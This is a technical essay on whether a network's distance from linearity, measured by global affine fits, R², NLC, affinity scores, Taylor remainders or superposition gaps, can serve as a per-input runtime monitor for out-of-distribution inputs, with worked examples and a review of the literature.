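# Distance from linearity as a monitoring signal for neural networks

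## What is measured and what a monitor needs from it

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. The function is nonlinear, but how far it departs from a linear one varies between networks and between inputs. Distance from linearity is any measure of the gap between a network's output and the output of a linear approximation to it. When measured for a single input, it might be useful for safety, because an unusually large gap could indicate that the input is unlike the training data or that the output will be unexpected. Most published detectors measure something related, such as the slope of the network or the curvature of its training loss, so it matters exactly what each one computes.

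### Affine maps and ReLU networks

A network's input-output map f takes an input x to an output f(x). The map is affine if f(x) = Ax + b for a fixed matrix A and a fixed vector b. The same step in the input then produces the same step in the output from any starting point. Strictly, "linear" requires b = 0, but machine-learning usage is looser. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines "continuous piecewise linear" functions but notes that they are actually piecewise affine. The looser sense suits networks because their layers normally include a constant term.

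Most of the arithmetic in a network is affine. A composition of affine maps is also affine, so a network needs some other operation between its layers to compute anything more. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces x by max(0, x). In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) define a ReLU network as a chain of affine maps with a ReLU applied to every component between them. Each hidden unit is either active and passes its value on unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. If we fix which units are active, every ReLU multiplies its input by one or zero, so the whole chain is a single affine map. A linear region is a set of inputs on which a ReLU network is exactly affine. The network's output is continuous across the boundaries between regions.

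Stargalla and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and six hidden units that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). For inputs with y > x > 0, four of the six units are active and the output is −x. Elsewhere the output is −y or 0, so it is always one of three affine functions. The literature contains six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region (some depend on which units are active, others only on the function), and they give counts from three to seven for this network. Region counts from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same definition.

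Listing the regions is infeasible for networks of practical size. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) notes that in trained networks the number of regions typically grows as a polynomial in the number of ReLU units, whose degree is the input dimension, and image inputs often have a thousand dimensions or more. A monitor therefore has to use what it can compute around one input.

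### Slope, curvature and distance from the data

The Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and it gives the network's slope at a point. Inside a linear region, the Jacobian is the matrix A. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of one output, and it gives the curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes. An affine map has a constant Jacobian and a Hessian of zero.

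Within each linear region of a ReLU network, the Hessian with respect to the inputs is zero, and on a boundary between regions with different slopes it does not exist. The slope changes only at these boundaries, so input curvature computed at a single point will almost always be zero, however nonlinear the network is overall. A monitor has to compare points some finite distance apart to detect the nonlinearity.

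A measure of curvature must also specify the function and the variables. The last layer of a classifier produces logits, one raw score per class, which softmax turns into probabilities. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 10x, that difference is exactly linear in x, but the probability of the favoured class is 1/(1 + e^(−10x)), which bends sharply near x = 0 and is nearly flat further out. The choice of variables matters too. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* gave the example a·sin(x) + b·cos(y), which is linear in a and b but nonlinear in x and y. Similarly, very wide networks can be nearly linear in their weights but nonlinear in their inputs, and a monitor that scores inputs needs linearity in the inputs.

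Slope, curvature and distance from the training data are easy to confuse, but some one-variable functions show how they differ. Suppose all the training inputs lay between −1 and 1, and training produced one of the functions below.

| Function | Input | Slope there | Curvature there | Distance from the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10x | 100 | 10 | 0 | 99 |
| x² | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
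| max(0, x − 2) | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The function 10x is steep and perfectly linear. A detector that responds to slope would give it a high score everywhere, while one that responds to distance from linearity would give it zero everywhere, including at 100, far outside the training data. The function x² is flat at 0, in the middle of the data, but curves there. The last function has neither slope nor curvature at 1.9, but it has a crease 0.1 away, so it is not affine within any radius larger than 0.1. Local nonlinearity is this failure to be affine within a chosen radius, and it is closer to what a monitor of bending would measure than curvature at a point is.

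### What a runtime monitor does

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes runtime monitors as fault-tolerance mechanisms that observe a component's inputs, behaviour and outputs while it operates and can trigger a mitigation when they detect an anomaly. The paper's test case is a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One of the monitors tested measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flags the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

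Other monitors also use a score, a threshold and an alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that scores a language model's output step by step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. The system may then stop generating, call a stronger verifier or request human review.

Whoever chooses the threshold usually lacks a good sample of future failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, sets the threshold from held-out successful runs so that the false alarm rate on new successful runs stays below a bound the operator picks. This guarantee assumes that the new successful runs are statistically exchangeable with the old ones. It does not bound missed failures, which depend on how informative the score is. No threshold can make an uninformative score useful.

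An input is in-distribution (ID) if it is drawn from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Dario and colleagues distinguish changes in the form of the data, such as different weather or a different camera, from changes in content, such as an object of a class that training never covered. They also stress that OOD inputs are not the same as errors, because networks handle some OOD inputs correctly and fail on some ID ones. They would therefore not call a score computed from a model's own outputs an OOD monitor, since an alarm could come from either an OOD input or the model's error on an ID one. They would judge such a score, including distance from linearity, by whether it anticipates errors.

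In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of popular detectors. Detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty conflate uncertainty with being OOD, and detectors based on its internal features conflate distance in feature space with being OOD. Larger models and more data do not remove the resulting errors. The same criticism applies to a score based on bending, because bending is a property of the function, while being OOD depends on where the input came from. The two may occur together, but this needs to be shown.

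Papers mostly report such tests with two numbers, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half (*Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, 2025). Chance is 50%. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, so its meaning depends on which class a source counts as positive. *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (2025) counts OOD as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ID as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs missed when 95% of ID inputs pass. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, treats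 OOD as positive for AUROC but measures FPR95 at the threshold where 95% of ID data is correctly classified.

FPR95 can depend heavily on which class is treated as positive. Suppose that 90 of 100 OOD inputs score above all 100 ID inputs, and the other 10 score below them all. AUROC is 90%. If ID is the positive class, FPR95 is 10%, because only the ten low-scoring OOD inputs are accepted as ID. If OOD is the positive class, catching 95 of the OOD inputs requires a threshold below every ID input, so FPR95 is 100%. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in operation.

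### The hypothesis and what it requires

Training adjusts the weights to reduce error on the training inputs, so it directly controls the function only where there are data. The hypothesis under test is that the function is therefore less orderly away from the data, so that unusual bending indicates an unfamiliar input. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who disclaimed any expertise, similarly guessed that networks may be mostly linear in-distribution and strongly nonlinear outside it.

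Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, hypothesised that a network learns smooth transformations between layers for in-distribution (ID) data but not for out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Their analysis of text classifiers suggests that training mostly alters the region where ID data lie and smooths it. Training largely leaves the OOD region unchanged, except on some harder tasks, where that region becomes sharper. They measure smoothness by the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, which reflects slope, so even a linear function such as 10x counts as rough.

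*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites experiments in which the number of linear regions near the training data drops significantly late in training. This evidence relates more directly to bending because fewer regions means fewer creases, though the count doesn't measure how sharp each crease is.

A network could just as plausibly be less linear near the data than far from it. A classifier has to bend somewhere to separate its classes, the classes are where the data are, and nothing requires the function to bend where there are no data. Only measurement can decide between this account and the opposite one, so a monitor can't rely on a plausible mechanism alone.

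A monitor first needs a score that separates in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution inputs. Jelenić and colleagues formally require a threshold that nearly all in-distribution inputs score below and nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different distribution score above. They add that no score achieves this perfectly in practice.

The operator must also know the direction of the difference in advance, because the threshold is set before the unfamiliar inputs arrive. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) describes image generators trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) or on CelebA (celebrity faces) that assign higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of image they were trained on. An alarm for low likelihood would have missed the house numbers. The direction can also differ between gradient measures. Huang, Geng and Li (2021),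 in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, found larger gradients for ID data, whereas Jelenić and colleagues found larger Jacobians for OOD data. These results do not conflict, because Huang and colleagues took the gradient of a different function, the divergence between the classifier's output probabilities and a uniform distribution. But they show that what a large gradient indicates evidently depends on which gradient is measured. An AUROC of 20% is as informative as one of 80% if the operator knows to flip the sign, but learning that requires OOD examples.

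Finally, a monitor has to compute the score soon enough for it to be useful, and there is little time for this when an aircraft is on its final approach. With the method Jelenić and colleagues describe, computing a full Jacobian J takes one pass through the function for every input dimension. They avoid this by drawing random vectors v and w and computing the square of wᵀJv. Averaging this value over many draws estimates the sum of the squared entries of J, and they use 50 draws. Measures of bending also require extra computation, because they generally involve running the network at several points around the same input.

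### Linear representations are a separate matter

Much of the talk about networks being "linear" concerns something else. The LessWrong post, which first appeared on its author's blog as *DL models are secretly linear* (2023), proposes that networks are "(almost) completely secretly linear inside". The claim is about activations, the numbers that the intermediate layers produce: a concept such as "wearing sunglasses" corresponds to a direction among them, which one can read off, add or remove. One reader proposed a direct check, comparing f(x + y) with f(x) + f(y) on real images. The author replied that the input-output map is clearly nonlinear and that the post had never meant otherwise. (The check would need a small repair in any case, since an affine map fails it by exactly b.)

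Under a related post, *Don't dismiss simple alignment approaches*, a reader asked whether anyone had a metric for how linear a model's representations are. A reply suggested training a linear classifier to detect a chosen concept from the activations and using its accuracy as the metric. For example, one could run positive and negative sentences through the language model BERT and measure how well a linear classifier recovers the sentiment. Another reader preferred to erase the concept from the activations and test whether the model could still use it.

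A linear classifier on a network's hidden units can be perfectly accurate even when the network's map is nonlinear. For example, no linear classifier can compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, from the raw inputs. A network with two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), computes it as h₁ − 2h₂. A linear classifier on h₁ and h₂ therefore gets all four cases right, although the network's slope changes along two lines that divide the input space into three linear regions. In an affine network, whose distance from linearity is zero, a linear classifier on any layer would get at most three of the four cases right. The classifier's accuracy is also a single figure for one concept over a whole dataset, whereas a monitor needs a figure for each input.

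## The gap to one best-fitting linear map

One way to score an input is to fit one affine map to the whole network and measure how far the network's output at that input lies from the map's output. The fit depends on a reference distribution, the inputs over which the map should match the network as closely as possible. A monitor would normally use the training data as its reference.

### The least-squares fit

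Least squares picks the matrix A and the vector b that minimise the average squared gap

E‖f(x) − Ax − b‖²,

where E is the average over the reference distribution. For any given A, the best b makes the average gap zero, so b = E[f(x)] − A E[x]. At the best A, the gap is also uncorrelated with every input coordinate, because any remaining correlation would let a small change in A shrink the gap further. This condition works out to Cov(f, x) = A Cov(x). Here Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and Cov(f, x) contains the covariance of each output with each input. If Cov(x) has an inverse, then

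A = Cov(f, x) Cov(x)⁻¹.

The global residual at an input x is r(x) = f(x) − Ax − b, and a monitor could use its length as a score. Because r(x) is uncorrelated with x, the variance of the outputs splits exactly into the variance of the affine part and the average squared residual. R² is the affine part's share. The share left unexplained is

1 − R² = E‖r(x)‖² / Var(f),

where Var(f) adds up the variances of all the outputs. The root-mean-square (RMS) residual is therefore √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the output. That is 10% of the standard deviation when R² is 0.99, but already 22% when R² is 0.95.

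### Gaussian inputs and the average slope

When the inputs are Gaussian, A is the average Jacobian. This follows from Stein's lemma, which in one dimension is an integration by parts. A Gaussian density p with mean μ and variance σ² satisfies p′(x) = −(x − μ)p(x)/σ². The average slope is the integral of f′(x)p(x), and moving the derivative from f to p turns it into E[f(x)(x − μ)]/σ². This equals Cov(f, x)/σ², the least-squares slope. In several dimensions, the lemma is Cov(f, x) = E[J(x)] Cov(x), so A = E[J(x)]. The result also holds for a ReLU network, because the function is continuous and a random input almost never lands on one of its creases.

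For other input distributions, the average Jacobian and the least-squares map can differ greatly. Suppose the inputs form two tight clusters at −1 and 1, and the network outputs −1 across the first cluster and 1 across the second. The network's slope is zero at every data point, so the average Jacobian is zero, but the least-squares slope is about 1. A classifier trained on well-separated classes could behave similarly.

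### One ReLU unit

For a single unit f(x) = max(0, x) with standard normal input, the slope is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the other half, so A = 0.5. The intercept b is the unit's average output, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The output variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341, and the affine part has variance 0.25, so R² is about 0.73. The remaining variance of 0.091 gives an RMS residual of about 0.30.

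Since max(0, x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the residual is r(x) = |x|/2 − 0.399. At x = 5 the unit outputs 5 and the affine fit gives 2.90, so the residual is 2.10. This is about seven times the usual size, although the unit is exactly linear there and its only crease is at x = 0. At the crease, the residual is only 1.3 times the usual size. A large global residual therefore shows that the network's output is far from the overall linear trend, but not that the network bends near the input.

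An input of 5 is very unusual for a standard normal distribution, so an alarm at 5 would be correct, but the same alarm could be raised without running the network. For any threshold above 0.399, the residual exceeds the threshold exactly when |x| exceeds a corresponding threshold. At any false alarm rate below about 11%, the monitor would therefore flag the same inputs as a rule that checks only the input's distance from the mean. The two scores will not match this closely in a real network, but a fair test of the global residual should still include distance from the mean as a baseline.

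### Exact fits for small networks

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the exact fit for a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂g(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where g is a nonlinearity, such as ReLU, that acts on each hidden unit separately. If x is Gaussian, the input to the hidden units, y = W₁x + b₁, is Gaussian too. The average output of each unit therefore depends only on the mean m and standard deviation s of that unit's input. For ReLU the average is mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s), where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The fit also requires the covariance between the output of unit i and input coordinate j, which is Cov(yᵢ, xⱼ) E[g′(yᵢ)] by Stein's lemma.

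For ReLU, E[g′(yᵢ)] is the probability that unit i is active. Putting this into the formula for A gives A = W₂PW₁, where P is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities. The best affine map replaces each unit's on-off switch with the probability that the unit is on.

Belrose and Rigg get a quadratic approximation by appending every product xᵢxⱼ to the input vector and fitting an affine map to the longer vector. This requires averages of the form E[g(yᵢ)xₖxₗ], which involve several variables at once. They reduce each average to integrals over yᵢ alone by splitting xₖ and xₗ each into a linear prediction from yᵢ and a Gaussian remainder independent of yᵢ. The method extends to mixtures of Gaussians, and in principle to polynomials of any degree, but the amount of computation grows quickly. An image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels and so 307,720 distinct products,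 whose covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. In their experiment, they therefore computed the quadratic coefficients for standard normal inputs, where that matrix is diagonal, and then adjusted them by gradient descent.

The experiment used an MNIST classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The reference distribution was a mixture of Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the digit classes. At the end of training, the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. Belrose and Rigg give no final figure for the linear fit, but they plot the share of variance it left unexplained over training. That share fell in the first few hundred steps, began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000, and kept rising until about step 4,000. The quadratic fit's unexplained share stayed nearly constant during this rise. They interpret this as a shift from linear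 features to largely quadratic ones. The early fall disappeared when they measured the gap by KL divergence, which compares predicted probabilities, so the direction of a trend can depend on the measure.

An operator who trained the network further would have to refit the map and reset the threshold. A monitor based on a quadratic fit would usually have a smaller residual, but far from the data the residual would become large almost regardless of what the network did. This is because a quadratic generally grows with the square of the distance from the data, while a ReLU network grows at most in proportion to that distance.

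Belrose and Rigg also used the affine map to attack the network. They ranked input directions by how much each affects the map's output, using a singular value decomposition of A, and removed the top-ranked directions from every test image. Removing four brought the network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten that affect the map's output, out of 784, brought it to roughly chance, although a person could still read the digits. The accuracy of the linear and quadratic fits fell almost in parallel with the network's, which Belrose and Rigg take as evidence that the fits capture its out-of-distribution behaviour.

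The altered images are unlike the training data, and both the network and the affine map fail on them. Once all ten directions are gone, the affine map gives the same output b for every image. If the network's outputs also stay near b, the global residual will be small and the monitor will not raise an alarm. Belrose and Rigg measured accuracy on these images, not residuals, so whether this happens is unknown. But a network can clearly fail through the linear part of its computation, which a score for nonlinearity does not measure.

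### Fitting the map from samples

Closed formulas cover only shallow networks and convenient distributions, so for most networks one has to estimate the fit from samples. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) estimates it for the feed-forward blocks of a transformer, the network type behind most language models. The method collects 10,000 input vectors and the block's outputs, subtracts the means, and decomposes the inputs into singular directions. Ordinary least squares divides by each direction's singular value s, which amplifies noise when s is tiny. The paper instead multiplies by s/(s² + 0.01), which is close to 1/s when s is large and close to zero when s is tiny.

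Training the affine map by gradient descent is less reliable than solving for it exactly. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) solved the least-squares problem exactly for each feed-forward block of three small language models. R² on held-out text ranged from 0.22 to 0.996. For one block of GPT-2, the exact solution reached 0.95, but a linear layer trained for 3,000 steps reached only about 0.25. The block's inputs vary tens of millions of times more in some directions than in others, and gradient descent learns the low-variance directions very slowly. Most of the residual from this undertrained map would come from incomplete training rather than the network's nonlinearity.

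More data cannot determine the linear map in directions where the reference data never vary. The corner pixels of MNIST images, for example, are always black, so Cov(x) has no inverse and the data do not constrain the entries of A for those pixels. A regularised fit sets these entries to zero, whereas the average Jacobian generally gives them other values. With a Gaussian reference, the unregularised minimum-norm fit and the average Jacobian fit the data equally well but give different residuals for an image with a bright corner. Unfamiliar inputs may well differ from the training data in such directions, and their scores then depend partly on an arbitrary choice of how to fit the map.

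### What R² means for an alarm

When R² is near 1, the residual is usually small compared with the variation in the output, so an input that the linear map fits poorly could stand out clearly. But the map may also fit unfamiliar inputs well. For example, if a network computes 10x, the best linear map matches it exactly and the residual is zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones.

R² can also be high when the remaining gaps matter, because it weights outputs by their variance. In the GPT-2 block that Whipp examined, one output feature had about 100 times the median variance, and a fit that did well on a few such features would have a high overall R². Directions with little variance can still be essential to the model. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the 8 of GPT-2's 768 activation directions with the most variance. This preserved about 95% of the variance,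 but perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. A monitor could partly correct for this by dividing each output's residual by its usual size before combining the residuals.

When R² is near 0, the best affine map is almost constant, so the global residual is almost the same as the output minus its average. An alarm based on this residual would go off when the output was unusual, which might be useful but could be detected without an affine fit.

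### Other measures over a distribution

Philipp and Carbonell proposed an earlier measure, the nonlinearity coefficient (NLC), to predict before training whether a network would generalise well. Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, define it as

NLC = √( E[tr(J(x) Cov(x) J(x)ᵀ)] / tr Cov(f) ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The numerator is the output variance one would expect if the slope at each point held across the whole spread of inputs, and the denominator is the actual output variance. For an affine map the two are equal, so the NLC is 1 however steep the map is. This avoids the confusion between steepness and nonlinearity that affects the raw Jacobian. For the ReLU unit the NLC is √(0.5/0.341), or 1.21. With Gaussian inputs, NLC² − R² is the variance of the Jacobian around its average, weighted by the input covariance and divided by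 the output variance.

Philipp and Carbonell sampled 750 fully connected architectures across three datasets. The lowest test errors came from networks whose NLC was roughly between 1 and 3 before training. The NLC also compounds with depth. For a network with 48 ReLU layers, multiplying the single-layer values predicts an NLC of 9,793, and they measured 7,376. They also report a linear approximation error of 0.222 for ReLU, which is the power the best linear fit loses divided by the power it keeps. The worked example gives the same value, 0.091/(0.25 + 0.399²) = 0.222.

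Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model*, measure how much the Jacobian varies across samples in networks that predict brain activity from features of the image a person is viewing. For each output, they compute d(x) = ‖J(x) − E[J]‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between the slopes at x and the average slopes. Their index, JNE, is the standard deviation of d(x) across samples. For an affine map, d(x) is always zero, so JNE is also zero. On brain data, JNE was lowest in the primary visual cortex and highest in higher-order visual areas.

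However, some nonlinear functions also have a JNE of zero by this formula. The ReLU unit has slopes of 0 and 1, which average 0.5 under standard normal input, so d(x) is 0.5 at every input except the crease, where the slope is undefined. The standard deviation of d(x) is therefore zero, and so is JNE. Gao and colleagues did find a peak at the crease when they moved a narrow window of inputs across ReLU, but they had rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, which would make even a tiny peak look tall.

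Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *From Alexnet to Transformers*, take a different approach, based on optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Let X be the input to an activation function and Y its output. They first compute the affine map T(x) = Ax + b that would carry X to Y most cheaply if both were Gaussian. Its matrix is

A = Cov(Y)^½ (Cov(Y)^½ Cov(X) Cov(Y)^½)^(−½) Cov(Y)^½,

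and b matches the means. The affinity score is then

ρ = 1 − W₂(T(X), Y) / √(2 tr Cov(Y)),

where W₂ is the root-mean-square distance that points must travel under the cheapest matching of the two distributions. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 for any affine map whose matrix is symmetric and positive definite. For the ReLU unit it is 0.62. More generally, for an increasing function of one variable it works out to 1 − √(1 − √R²), so it ranks such functions exactly as R² does.

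Outside that case, the affinity score and R² can disagree completely, because W₂ compares two collections of values without regard to which input produced which output. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, then so is 2|x| − 1, so this V-shaped function gets a perfect affinity score of 1 although its R² is 0. The affine function −x scores below 1 if the distribution of x is skewed. Bouniot and colleagues apply the score to activation functions, many of which never decrease, so these cases matter less there than they would for a whole network. They prefer their score to R² partly because R² has no lower bound, but this is true only when the fit lacks an intercept or is evaluated on other data. They also object that the NLC requires a differentiable network and so cannot handle most ReLU networks as it stands. However, a ReLU network lacks a derivative only where its linear pieces meet, and Philipp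 and Carbonell computed the NLC for ReLU networks without difficulty.

| Measure | Value for an affine map | Value for the ReLU unit, standard normal input |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained share, 1 − R² | 0 | 0.27 |
| NLC | 1 | 1.21 |
| JNE | 0 | 0 |
| Affinity score | 1 if the matrix is symmetric and positive definite | 0.62 |

### One number per model cannot flag one input

Each measure in the table depends on both a function and a distribution, so it is constant once both are fixed. A monitor that gave every input the same score would have an AUROC of 50%, however accurately that score described the network.

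Recomputing the measure with the new input included does not help much. Suppose the reference sample for the ReLU unit contains 9,999 typical inputs, and the input 5 arrives as the ten-thousandth. R² rises only slightly, from 0.7335 to about 0.7338. This is the wrong direction for an alarm, and it happens because the extreme input adds proportionally more to the output variance than to the residual.

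A monitor scores each input separately, so it needs the term that input contributes before averaging. For R² this is the squared global residual. For the NLC it is tr(J(x) Cov(x) J(x)ᵀ), which reflects only slope and so is the same for the ReLU unit at 0.1 and at 5. Gao and colleagues define a per-sample version of JNE, the squared difference between the deviation d(x) and its average, and use it to compare the brain's responses to different categories of image. This would make an odd alarm, because an input whose slopes exactly matched the average would score high whenever most other inputs deviated from it. Using d(x) itself would be more natural, although it compares slopes, not outputs.

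Measures over a distribution can still reveal that a whole batch of inputs has changed. Bouniot and colleagues define a network's nonlinearity signature as the list of affinity scores for all its activation functions. In conference slides, they report how far the signatures of 33 image classifiers moved when the inputs changed from ImageNet photographs to other data. The average distance was 0.28 for CIFAR-10, 0.26 for the similar CIFAR-100 and 0.77 for random data. These distances do not indicate whether the networks became more or less linear, and an operator would have to wait for a batch of unfamiliar inputs to accumulate.

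### The choice of reference distribution

For the same network and input, the global residual can be large or negligible depending on the reference. With the ReLU unit, we can see this by moving the mean of the reference while keeping its standard deviation at 1.

| Mean of the reference | Fitted slope | R² | RMS residual | Residual at x = 5 | Multiple of RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 4.83 | 67 |
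| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 2.10 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.995 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.8 |

The reference data have a mean of 2, so the input 5 lies three standard deviations above the mean, but its residual is smaller than usual and an alarm would miss it. The input −1 is equally far below the mean, beyond the crease, and its residual is about 13 times the usual size. The score therefore detects unfamiliar inputs only where the network departs from the trend in the reference data. How often that happens far from the data depends on how networks extrapolate, which is a theoretical question.

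The table also shows why R² alone is a poor guide to the size of the gap. The RMS residual is the same for means of −2 and 2, but R² is 0.09 at −2 and 0.995 at 2. At −2 the unit is mostly off and its output hardly varies, so the same small residual makes up most of the variance. In their slides, Bouniot and colleagues show a similar dependence for ReLU's affinity score, which rises from 0.13 to 1.0 as the inputs move from mostly negative to entirely positive.

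The best-fitting linear map for an inner part of a network also depends on the parts before it. Salfati replaced the blocks of a language model with affine maps one after another. Each replacement changed the distribution of inputs to later blocks, and over five replacements the R² of the fits dropped from 0.94 to 0.60. Fine-tuning the early layers of a deployed model could similarly affect a monitor attached to a later layer. The residuals of ordinary inputs would then grow, and the false alarm rate would rise until someone refitted the map.

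## Testing linearity around a single input

The global residual can be large even where the network is exactly linear, because it compares the output with a trend fitted to inputs elsewhere. A local test uses only the network's behaviour near the input x. One such test subtracts the tangent at x from the network's output at nearby inputs and measures the remainder. Another checks whether the output at the average of several nearby inputs equals the average of their outputs.

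### The Taylor remainder

For a step δ away from x, the tangent (or first-order Taylor) approximation predicts the output f(x) + J(x)δ. The Taylor remainder is the error of that prediction:

R(δ) = f(x + δ) − f(x) − J(x)δ.

To compute the remainder, one runs the network at x, finds the slope there, and subtracts the resulting linear prediction from the network's actual output at x + δ. An affine map, however steep, has a remainder of zero for every step. For a smooth output with Hessian H at x, the remainder is about ½δᵀHδ when the step is small.

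Research on explaining predictions uses the same quantity under the name "infidelity". In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) consider explanations that give each input feature a weight. They measure the average squared difference between the output change that the weights predict and the actual change, over a chosen distribution of steps. If the weights are the gradient, infidelity is the mean squared Taylor remainder. They prove that the weights that minimize infidelity approach the gradient as the steps shrink to zero. For larger steps, these weights combine gradients averaged along each step.

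The slope at a single point can be a poor guide to the function around it. For example, x + 0.01 sin(100x) stays within 0.01 of the straight line x, but its slope at 0 is 2. For a step of 0.5 from 0, the tangent gives 1 and the function gives about 0.50, so the remainder is about −0.50 even though the function is nearly straight.

Something similar seems to happen in real networks. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) reports the mean squared Taylor remainder of ReLU classifiers over balls of several radii. For the predicted class's logit on CIFAR-10, it was 0.30 at radius 0.25 and 5.0 at radius 1. The root mean square remainder therefore grew about fourfold when the radius grew fourfold, whereas smooth curvature would make it grow sixteenfold. This proportional growth suggests that, even at the smallest radius, the slope at the input differed from the slope around it. Replacing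 the gradient with an average of gradients at nearby points cut the mean squared error at radius 0.25 from 0.30 to 0.013.

### The superposition gap

If some weights αᵢ add up to one, an affine map gives the same result whether one averages the inputs vᵢ or the outputs f(vᵢ). (The weights must add up to one for the constant b to cancel.) The superposition gap is the difference between the two results. In the simplest case, the inputs are x + δ and x − δ with weights of one half, and their average is x itself:

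G(δ) = ½f(x + δ) + ½f(x − δ) − f(x).

This symmetric gap takes three runs of the network and no derivatives. For a smooth output, Taylor's theorem gives

f(x ± δ) ≈ f(x) ± ∇f(x)ᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ.

Averaging the Taylor expansions of f(x+δ) and f(x−δ) cancels the slope terms, and subtracting f(x) leaves G(δ) ≈ ½δᵀHδ. The third-order terms cancel too, so the approximation is good for small steps. For eˣ at 0 with a step of 0.1, ½δᵀHδ is 0.005 and G(δ) is 0.005004, while the first-order Taylor remainder is 0.00517.

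The symmetric gap is also the average of the remainders R(δ) and R(−δ), so an unrepresentative slope at x cancels out. For x + 0.01 sin(100x), the gap is zero at 0 and never exceeds 0.02 anywhere. The same cancellation hides some real bending, as with x³ at 0, where the gap is zero at every radius although the remainder for a step of 0.5 is 0.125. Running both tests covers both cases. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) applies both to interventions inside a transformer, where both errors stay small only for small interventions.

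Gaps can be positive or negative, so they can cancel when a monitor averages them over several steps. For example, the function x₁² − x₂² curves upwards along the first axis and downwards along the second. At the origin, a step of length r gives a gap of r² along the first axis and −r² along the second, so the average is zero. Over random directions, the average of ½δᵀHδ is r² tr(H)/2d, where d is the number of input features, so it is zero whenever the upward and downward curvatures add up to zero. Averaging the absolute or squared gaps prevents this cancellation. For x₁² − x₂², the root-mean-square gap over all directions is 0.71r².

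### Why a ReLU network needs a finite radius

The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero at almost every input, because the slope changes only at the boundaries between linear regions. A step that stays within one region has a remainder of exactly zero, as *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) proves.

The function ReLU(x − 1) has its crease at x = 1, so the input x = 0.9 is 0.1 away from it. At radius 0.05, the symmetric gap compares the outputs at 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, which are all 0, so the gap is 0. At radius 0.5, the outputs at 0.4 and 1.4 are 0 and 0.4. Their average is 0.2 and the output at 0.9 is 0, so the gap is 0.2.

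A single formula covers both creases and smooth curves. In one dimension, the symmetric gap at radius r is

G(r) = ½ ∫ (r − |t|) f″(x + t) dt, with t running from −r to r.

The gap is thus a weighted sum of the curvature along the segment, with the weight falling to zero at the ends. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the Hessian of a ReLU network has no ordinary value at a crease but is well defined under an integral. Inside the integral, the crease contributes a spike whose size is the change in slope. The crease in the example changes the slope by 1 at a distance of 0.1, so the formula gives ½(0.5 − 0.1) = 0.2, which matches the direct calculation.

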